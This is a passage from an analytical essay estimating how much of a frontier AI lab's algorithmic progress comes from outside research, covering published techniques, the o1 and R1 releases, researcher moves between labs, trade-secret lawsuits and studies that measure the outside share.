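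These gaps include the time the adopter took to notice the idea, test it and train a model. A lab that stopped receiving new research today would therefore still have some months of recent outside ideas to work through, and its first few models might be no worse. Automated researchers would probably use up those ideas faster, since they could read every paper on the day it appeared and start testing immediately.

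### The cost of using other people's ideas

In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the name "absorptive capacity" to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that firms build this ability largely by doing research themselves. Research spending therefore produces new knowledge and also helps a firm use knowledge produced elsewhere. A firm that cut its own research to rely on its rivals' work would soon be unable to follow that work.

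Good ideas are hard to recognise because published gains are often overstated. *Tune the Baseline First* tested a variant of Muon whose inventor had reported an improvement over the ordinary version. When the ordinary version was tuned equally carefully, about 90% of the advantage disappeared in the smallest models. The remaining share was real, and it rose from 10% to 13% to 21% as the models got larger. Establishing this took 81 training runs on tiny models, with at most 15 million active parameters. A lab that believed the original claim would have expected far too much, but one that gave up after a single small test might have discarded something useful at scale.

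Small tests can also miss a good idea, because some algorithms help mainly at large scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of Shazeer's 2019 memory-saving design, which researchers first tested mainly on models too small for memory to matter much. Josephson's team also tried several techniques on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Even at that size, three of them, including FlashAttention, together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The Transformer is worth a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. The team tested only one model size and relied partly on older papers to classify the techniques, so the line between those that need scale and those that don't is uncertain. Still, if the most valuable ideas show their benefits only at scale, academics with few chips will struggle to prove that they work, and a lab that reads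 their papers will have to run the large tests itself.

Published research can also contain mistakes that are hard to detect without large training runs. In 2020 OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, and labs that followed it used too little data. Google DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction came late because the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of very expensive runs.

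Checking a single idea can take fairly little computation. Before Zhipu chose DeepSeek Sparse Attention for GLM-5, it trained four other designs on a 9-billion-parameter model, each for 190 billion tokens. The worst lost 30 points on a test of long documents and the best lost about 6, whereas DeepSeek's method lost less than half a point in a separate trial. Measured as parameters times tokens, training the four rejected designs took about 0.6% as much computation as training GLM-5. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the AliceAI team tried one of Moonshot's attention methods on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters before using it in a model of 80 billion. In the smaller models, it raised maths scores by 2 to 6 points.

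But labs check many ideas, including their own. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can read everything their rivals publish.

A lab partly controls $\omega$, the fraction of outside research that reaches it in usable form. This fraction rises with the lab's expertise and with the compute it has for testing. In a software-only takeoff, expertise would grow greatly but compute would not, so tests of outsiders' ideas would compete for chips with tests of the lab's own. A lab cut off from outside research would free up the compute it had used to screen papers, so its net loss would be smaller than the total value of the ideas it had been importing.

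### What o1 gave away, and what R1 added

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that scores kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

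Rivals still caught up quickly. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Even if the rumour is true, the actual lag was probably longer, since OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, and they guess, with much less confidence, that o1 took ten times as many.

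One possible explanation is what Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Once rivals know that a result is possible, they put effort into it that they would otherwise have spread across many uncertain bets.

Protein folding is a cleaner example. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but it gave only a high-level outline of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the team published theirs, so the team had worked without it. The outline and the knowledge that the problem could be solved were enough to get them most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The details they lacked may explain some of the remaining gap, but they also seem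 to have used about half as much compute.

Parallel discovery could explain much of the o1 case too. DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm it later used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times, scores the answers, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely in future. The usual method at the time also needed a second model to estimate how well each attempt was going, and GRPO avoids that extra computation. DeepSeek may still have learned from OpenAI that a very large amount of this training would be worthwhile, which is useful to know before committing scarce chips.

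DeepSeek's R1 report then supplied most of what OpenAI had left out. DeepSeek had applied GRPO to an existing general-purpose model, using maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Long chains of reasoning developed even without human examples to copy, although DeepSeek added some examples for the released version to make its reasoning readable. The report also described two methods that had not worked well for DeepSeek, grading each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of partial answers. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on methods like these. A rival could learn from the report to skip those experiments, which it could not have learned from a product launch.

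Because DeepSeek also released R1's weights, others could train smaller models on its outputs. This takes only about 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's count. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 94% on a set of maths problems, close to R1's 97%, but only 59% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. A lab that is behind can therefore gain a lot from a small amount of data. A leader with a stronger model has little to gain from imitating a weaker one, so it can mainly use the method from an open release.

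It is much less clear what R1 added for the labs that already had reasoning models. Google had released one in December 2024, and closed labs have little reason to disclose whether DeepSeek's report changed their training. It is also uncertain how these labs built reasoning models so soon after o1. Some of their researchers may have worked out the method from OpenAI's announcement and the public literature. Others may have learned about it through gossip or from new colleagues who had seen the work, and citations don't record either of those.

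## Knowledge that moves with staff

Job moves are easier to trace than gossip because well-known researchers usually announce them, but nobody records what the newcomers tell their colleagues. Some of what they bring is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No team succeeded from written instructions alone, and every team that succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built the laser. A similar skill in AI might be judging in the first days of a training run whether a sudden jump in the error rate will pass or ruin the run.

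Much of the rest could be written up in a paper, but the lab keeps it secret. A researcher at a leading lab learns how quickly to adjust the model's parameters at each stage of training, and how to rescue a run that becomes unstable. Those who prepare the data know which sources the lab uses, in what proportions, and how it filters them. Staff also know which published ideas the lab tried at full scale and dropped.

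Knowledge of what failed may be the most useful thing a recruit brings. Suppose a rival tested 20 changes to its training method on large models and kept two. A lab that hires someone who remembers the results can test those two and skip the other 18. In a software-only takeoff, one more human researcher would add almost nothing to the AI workforce, but a list of failed experiments would still save scarce compute.

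The list can also mislead. Someone who left Zhipu before its researchers got multi-head latent attention to work with Muon would have told a new employer that the two didn't work together.

### Moves between the labs in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

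Meta then started recruiting for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to the news site OODA Loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the salaries, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Keenable's machine-compiled *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven leading labs up to late August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, which 13 researchers joined in June 2025 alone, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. The total differs between versions of the list, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

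Several of Meta's recruits soon left again, some of them for OpenAI, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports. In 2026 most of the prominent moves were to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), gives the dates of three:

- On 19 May Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the Anthropic team that works on the first stage of training.
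- On 18 June Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper and co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI.
- On 19 June John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed.

In late July Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year. According to a report that Axios cites, she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to found another start-up, in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A departure like that doesn't necessarily end the exchange of ideas with the old employer.

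Zeki Data, a British company, made the most systematic count of staff moves, using public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So at least 60% of the leavers took what they knew to a direct competitor.

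| Lab | Share of recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per leaver (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind is near the top of one column and at the bottom of the other. Conditions there worsened between the two dates, but the columns also measure different things. A fast-growing company has many hires for each leaver even if a large share of its staff leaves. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind.

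Zeki also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models and in models that handle images and sound, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in these areas, compared with 15.6% of joiners. But if DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. These headcounts don't show whether the newcomers know as much as the people they replaced.

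### Skill, secrets and the courts

American law generally lets workers take their skill and experience to a new job, but not their employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run is a skill, but a file of training settings is probably a trade secret, and a worker who memorises the settings instead of copying the file still has no right to take them. Trade secrets can also include negative results, such as expensive research showing that a process will not work, according to the commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws.

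So the law can protect the list of 18 failed experiments, but that protection is very hard to enforce. A recruit who knows that an idea fails at large scale can suggest working on something else, and the old employer would struggle to detect this, let alone prove it in court.

Companies are nevertheless suing more. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, according to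 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

The second version of the suit focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer. Lin dismissed it on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend its claim. She ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

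The ruling does not decide xAI's separate suit against Li, a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. In February the FBI was trying to prove that Li had stolen trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. A worker who copies files therefore takes a serious personal risk. The hiring lab faces much less risk if it doesn't ask for secrets, and its managers can still ask newcomers what they used to work on.

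In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in a similar case over hardware. Apple says a court has ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, alleging that an employee whom Apple rehired after six months at OpenAI had access to details of a new device and to OpenAI's plans for later products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple denies using him to get OpenAI's secrets. If the allegation is true, six months was long enough to learn a company's plans for years ahead. Product plans are easier to take to a new employer than the skill to train a model, so the case is only a loose guide to AI research.

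### Why California matters

A company elsewhere might avoid such lawsuits with a non-compete agreement, which bars a worker from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all of these agreements with employees since 1872, and since 2024 the rule has applied wherever the worker signed. The state's courts also reject the argument that a worker should be kept out of a job because he or she would inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all have their headquarters in California, so a researcher can leave one and join another without a waiting period.

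The rule does not cover everybody. Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies have been using strict non-competes as well as high pay to keep their researchers. DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. A researcher who has to wait six months before joining a new lab brings the same skills, but the unpublished results they know will be six months old.

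### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has published a measurement of how much a recruit from a rival speeds up an AI lab. Economists have studied the question in other industries, mostly with patents, because a patent lists the earlier inventions it builds on.

In 2011 Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal compared how often firms cited inventors' old patents before and after hiring those inventors, using similar patents as a control. Hiring an inventor raised citations by about 219%. Almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own earlier work, and their role shrank surprisingly slowly. Much of what a firm gains from a recruit may therefore stay with that person for years and be lost if they leave.

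Effects on whole firms are usually smaller. In 2012 Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov found that Danish manufacturers that hired workers from more productive firms raised their productivity by an average of 0.35% a year. The gain was larger when the recruits had more education and skill, as AI researchers do.

American states tightened or loosened their non-compete laws at different times, which makes a useful natural experiment. In 2023 Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei used every such change between 1991 and 2014 and found that an average-sized tightening reduced patenting by 16–19% over the following ten years. Of these studies, theirs is the most relevant to the question of speed. But stricter rules also led to fewer new businesses, so the figure reflects more than the loss of knowledge that workers would have carried between existing firms.

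Shi (2026), in *Knowledge Generality, Competition and Growth*, used 16 major changes from the same years, 11 of which made enforcement stricter, to see how companies altered the kind of research they did. Shi scored each patent by how widely later inventors used it. A patent scores 0 if all the later patents that cite it belong to one technological field, and 0.5 if they divide equally between two. Shi then compared the company with the largest sales in each industry, the leader, with the others, the followers.

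Across 23,764 observations, stricter enforcement lowered followers' average score by 0.016 and raised leaders' by 0.021. Shi's explanation is that followers do general research partly to absorb what leaders know, and there is less to absorb when fewer workers move. Leaders, meanwhile, can do widely useful research with less fear that rivals will benefit. The effects are small (the followers' change is about 0.07 standard deviations), and they concern the breadth of research, not its pace.

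Shi's growth model also gives a reason to doubt that more leakage is always better. If ideas pass too easily to followers, leaders stop doing the general research that everyone could build on, and overall growth may fall. A lab that sealed itself off might therefore do somewhat more ambitious research, offsetting part of what it lost.

### How much one recruit could bring

These averages hide the cases that matter most for a leading lab, in which one person knows the results of expensive research. Suppose a rival does as much research as the lab and publishes none of it. A recruit who knows a tenth of what the rival found in the past six months brings about 18 days' worth of the rival's work. Ten such recruits a year, each knowing different findings, would bring half a year's worth, although they would make up only 0.5% of a staff of 2,000.

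All these numbers are invented, and the real value could be far lower, because recruits from the same team would know the same things and the lab may already have found many of the results itself. But the calculation shows how a few recruits could supply a large share of the ideas a lab gets from outside.

Market prices don't measure this either. Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from his start-up, but the deal also covered a licence to the company's technology and other members of its staff. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly 6% of its market value, more than $245 billion, in a single trading session, a fall The Next Web (2026) attributes to Jumper's exit. But investors were also reacting to several other senior departures that week, and they had no special knowledge of the secrets involved.

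### Hiring into a secret project

A secret project would restrict hiring mainly to keep its own ideas from getting out, but the same measures would reduce the knowledge that new staff bring in. Managers would vet candidates more carefully, which takes time and excludes some of them. They would probably hire fewer people from rivals, since someone with close friends at another lab is a security risk as well as a source of knowledge. They might also limit each employee's knowledge to one part of the work. People who left would then take less with them, but a recruit who knew a rival's data recipe would be of little help if the rules kept them from talking to the data team.

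Vetting delays would matter more as the project sped up. At the starting pace in Davidson and Houlden's model, a recruit from a rival that had not automated its research could easily arrive with results the lab had overtaken during vetting. The exceptions would be results from large experiments that the lab had no spare compute to run, and any results from a rival that had also automated its research.

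Keeping staff would also be difficult. Meta's recruits and Shazeer's second departure from Google suggest that even enormous pay does not keep researchers for long. Secrecy may also drive them away. DeepMind's losses coincided with tighter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. Staff also blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed. A leading project's compute would be a strong attraction, because top researchers also care about access to it.

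A lab that planned to seal itself off could hire heavily beforehand. Meta's 13 recruits in June 2025 show how quickly a rich company can gather people from several rivals. The recruits would bring what they knew when they joined, but once the lab was sealed off, it would have no new hires to tell it what rivals learned from later experiments.

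## How much of a lab's algorithmic progress comes from outside

Some labs publish the techniques in their models, and researchers can test how much compute each technique saves. This gives a rough estimate of the outside share, $s$, of a lab's research input, though it can't capture everything recruits tell their new colleagues. Depending on the method, the estimate for the same lab can be below a fifth or above four fifths.

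### Three measures of one lab

Suppose a lab improves its models with ten techniques in a year. Eight came from outsiders and raised efficiency by 10% each. The lab invented the other two, which each doubled efficiency. By a simple count, the outside share is 80%.

Weighting the techniques by their gains gives a lower outside share. Efficiency gains multiply, so researchers calculate each one's share on a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold gains each count as half of a hundredfold gain. The eight outside techniques together raised efficiency 2.1-fold and the lab's own two raised it fourfold, so outsiders supplied 35% of the gain.

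The figure falls again if the lab could have found some of the outside techniques itself. Suppose that without outsiders it would have found six of the eight before the end of the year and missed only two, worth 9% of the year's gain. But 9% is too low a value for $s$, because the lab would have had to use staff time and compute to find the six. Also, because of the parallel-work penalty, a lab that progresses 9% more slowly has lost more than 9% of its research input (17% with $\lambda$ at 0.5).

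The closest measure of what a lab would lose if cut off from outside research is the progress it would not have made alone, but nobody can observe this. Counting outside ideas or weighting them by their gains is easier, but usually overstates the loss because it ignores the lab's ability to find ideas itself and credits outsiders fully for ideas that every lab has known for years.

### Two ideas worth most of the gain

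In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

They began with ablation experiments, replacing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. They tested the optimiser, the way the model keeps track of word order, and several other parts. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM because the gains overlapped.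 Even with generous allowances for untested techniques, such as better data, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

To look for the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

$$L - 1.9 = A \, C^{-\alpha}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and $C$ is the training compute. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Measured by the compute each design needs to reach the same loss, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to $C^{1-0.067/0.093}$, or about $C^{0.28}$, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Later refinements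 to the Transformer hardly changed the exponent, so they gave about the same advantage at every scale.

The other gain that grew with scale was the Chinchilla rebalancing, DeepMind's 2022 correction of OpenAI's rule for balancing model size against data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the size of this gain instead of testing it, assuming that labs had followed OpenAI's rule until then. For many models, nobody knows whether the labs did.

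Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the gains are:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other techniques | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing thus make up 88% of the gain. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the work, reported 91% in an earlier version that extrapolated to 2025 compute. The total gain is much less stable than this share. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930 in their abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Even in the more careful of their two sensitivity tests, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two ideas still supply most of the gain in every test.

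According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the earlier version extrapolated results from tiny models to training runs five orders of magnitude larger. The total of 3,360 also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could reflect better data or techniques that labs never published. If a lab's own secret work produced all of that factor, it would account for about 19% of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale. But Parker Whitfill has argued that the method behind the 22,000 figure could overstate progress by about a factor of ten.

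Google researchers published the Transformer, and Google-owned DeepMind published the Chinchilla rebalancing. By this measure, the outside share is at most 12% for Google and at least 88% for every other lab. The same data can therefore suggest that a leading lab needs outside research a great deal or very little, depending on the lab.

Neither figure is a good guide to the next few years. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to about 352-fold at 2023 levels, because labs trained bigger models. A lab that had read the Transformer paper in 2017 and nothing afterwards would still have gained from that growth. Gundlach and colleagues' gains come to about a factor of 10, rather than 3,360, when measured from the Transformer onwards. In a software-only takeoff, compute stays fixed, so the Transformer's advantage would stop growing.

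Large gains also arrive rarely. A lab might get most of its gains from its own small improvements in a year without an advance as large as the Transformer, but if another lab published one, the outside share that year would be close to 1 for everyone else. A takeoff might last only a year, and a ten-year average is a poor predictor of the outside share in any one year.

### Counting techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

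A dated list of techniques helps separate old ideas from new ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the first stage of training, behind two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. The catalogue includes techniques that each developer reported using and earlier work that the developer credited as inspiration.

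Sorting the catalogue by who invented each technique, and then keeping only recent ones, gives quite different shares:

| | Llama 3 (Meta) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| All innovations in the catalogue | 24 | 17 |
| The developer's own | 4 | 5 |
| Outside share | 83% | 71% |
| Innovations from the 18 months before the model's technical report | 6 | 8 |
| The developer's own | 3 | 5 |
| Outside share | 50% | 38% |

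The recent techniques are more relevant to a lab cut off from outside research, because it would keep the old ones. Shortening the window from 18 months to 12 leaves the outside share at 50% for Llama 3 but lowers it to 17% for DeepSeek-V3, where one of six recent techniques came from outside. The counts are so small that one more or one fewer technique changes these shares a lot.

Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own work, which lowers the measured outside share. But both companies trailed the leading closed labs, so they had more to borrow, and leading labs may use techniques that no catalogue can include. The catalogue also includes little about training data, as only four of its 36 entries concern data or tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens.

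Older evidence suggests the share also varies widely between large labs. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced 26 innovations in the ten largest well-documented language models to the companies that introduced them. Google, not counting DeepMind, introduced 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. If each company had used all 26, outsiders would have supplied 46% of Google's, 81% of OpenAI's and 88% of Meta's. The real shares would be somewhat higher, because the list leaves out innovations that came only from universities. Cottier and colleagues call their choices of which innovations to include and where each originated somewhat arbitrary.

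Of the 27 entries in Barnett's catalogue that the developers took from others, 20 came from companies, including several of the labs' competitors, and seven came from universities. A lab could therefore lose much of its outside research if other companies stopped publishing, even if universities did not.

University research may also become less important as experiments get more expensive. Barnett estimated the compute used to develop each innovation from the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold. But about half of the innovations needed less compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, and researchers could have developed about half with eight Nvidia H100 chips. These estimates leave out failed attempts and later tests on large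 models, but they suggest that small groups can still contribute useful ideas.

### Progress that all labs share

Lists of techniques depend on what labs disclose. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the performance of the finished models instead. They collected 809 language models from between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on a difficult multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro and an estimate of its training compute. They excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use while thinking. Then they fitted this equation:

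$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s score, adjusted for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute. The left side converts the score to log-odds, which keep rising as scores approach 100%. $\delta_t$ is the average effect of the period in which a model came out, and $\nu_j$ is the average effect of the company that made it. $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder, which is specific to the individual model.

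Mertens and colleagues express the period and company effects as amounts of compute. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789, and releasing a model in the last period (mid-2024 to early 2025) instead of the first (late 2022 to autumn 2023) raised them by 0.692. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.877, and ten to the power of 0.877 is 7.5. Because of shared progress, a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last.

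Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models, and company effects explained about 14%. Nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. Compute explained much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute, and compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. But the share of progress that comes from outside research concerns only the progress that does not come from compute.

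Between those two models, shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds and the difference in company effects added 0.3, so shared progress made up 70% of the two combined. Mertens and colleagues also compared small models that reached the same modest score at different times. In that comparison, shared progress added 0.7 and company effects added 0.8, so shared progress made up 47%. These proportions measure the size of shared progress relative to company effects, not how much of a lab's progress comes from outside.

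The period effect includes any improvement that labs made at about the same time, even independently. If ten labs worked in complete isolation and each became 7.5 times as efficient, the regression would still show a shared gain of 7.5 times. The effect would also include secrets that spread through staff who changed jobs, which come from outside a lab but are not public. Labs that buy training data from the same suppliers may also improve together without sharing any research.

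The timing is also odd, because nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and the estimate for the last period is very slightly lower. A steady flow of published ideas should have kept raising the estimate. The model may be too crude to measure that flow well.

The company effect also reflects more than a company's own research. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models", whose outputs developers use to train other models, as one possible source. Microsoft has one of the largest effects, equivalent to using 60.5 times as much compute, relative to small developers. But Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had generated, so some of that advantage came from outside Microsoft.

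Training on another company's outputs seems to be common among labs that are behind. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI roughly guesses that the practice can cut the compute a model needs several-fold. A leading lab gains little from imitation, so its company effect is more likely to reflect its own work. But the estimates for leading closed labs are very uncertain because they rely on outsiders' guesses about training compute. OpenAI's effect is not statistically distinguishable from that of small developers.

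### If most of the gains come from data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and Barnett's catalogue has few entries about it. In September 2026 researchers tested how much of the missing progress could be due to data. They took one openly published training recipe (the model's design, optimiser and training settings) and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on all 49 combinations. The oldest recipe came from GPT-2 and the newest from OLMo 2, a fully open model. The oldest data set contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest drew on the whole web, using a classifier to pick pages likely to improve a model.

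The researchers scored each model on ten fairly easy tests and calculated how much compute the improvements had saved. At their largest training budget, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7, so data accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The two gains overlapped, because switching from the oldest data and recipe to the newest cut compute by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

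The result might not hold for large models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so removing the worst text helps it a lot, while a large model can learn from messier data. Many recipe improvements also mainly make very large training runs possible, and the experiment was too small to show their value. The experiment also left out text written by paid experts, synthetic data (text that AI models write) and reinforcement learning, all of which the leading labs use heavily.

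A broader list of what algorithmic progress has consisted of appears in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which has five categories:

- **Core learning algorithms** include the Transformer and later changes to designs and optimisers. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, these were probably worth less than a factor of 10 from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year.
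- **Long-context techniques** let models handle much longer texts. They matter a lot, but their value is hard to express as a compute saving.
- **Optimisations** fit a model to particular chips and a particular scale. They can save a lot of compute, but only up to a limit, since no chip can run at more than its full speed.
- **Data improvements** include work by human experts and training on the outputs of stronger models.
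- **New kinds of training and use**, such as reasoning and the handling of images, give models new abilities, so a figure for efficiency does not capture them well.

The same article applies most of these categories to nanochat, an openly published program that trains a model equal to GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI's original cost about $43,000, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. The writer, who says he has no experience of training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, core algorithms 5, optimisations 2.5 and data 8. Data would then account for 45%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 100-fold gain that did not come from hardware. Like the September experiment, these guesses suggest that data matters more than any other single category at small scale.

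A reader of the article argued that optimisations had contributed less. Large training runs have used between about 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed since 2019, with no strong upward trend, and engineers have had to work hard just to stop ever larger clusters from becoming less efficient. Readers also listed many techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as multi-head latent attention and Muon. A team member replied that these fell outside the study period, which ended in 2023. So the 12% share for small techniques may be too low for later years.

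The categories probably differ in how much of their progress comes from outside. Labs have published many of the core learning algorithms, so any lab can use them. Optimisations for one company's chips are much less useful to other labs, although some, like FlashAttention, work almost everywhere.

Data is harder to classify. Public data sets spread as easily as papers do, and every data set in the September experiment was free to download. Llama 3's developers also used an idea about high-quality data from a public project led by university researchers. But leading labs are spending billions of dollars on data they keep private, according to Epoch AI. Nobody can recover the full training data from a model's released weights, so a rival has to copy the data's effects by training on the model's outputs.

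Much of a lab's private data comes from contractors such as Surge AI, whose revenue had passed $1 billion by 2024. The lab pays for this work, so it is not a research spillover. But a contractor that works for several labs may learn what one wants and offer something similar to the others. Nobody has measured how much this happens. Data work probably spills over less than work on model designs, at least for a leading lab.

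### A range for the outside share

The public methods in these studies also allow a rough estimate of the outside share. In the September experiment, public recipes and data together became about 1.6 times as efficient each year. The guesses for nanochat imply a yearly gain of about 1.9 times. If a leading lab's software improves threefold a year, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, public progress at these rates would account for 41% to 60% of the lab's progress on a logarithmic scale. If it improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the share would be 20% to 29%.

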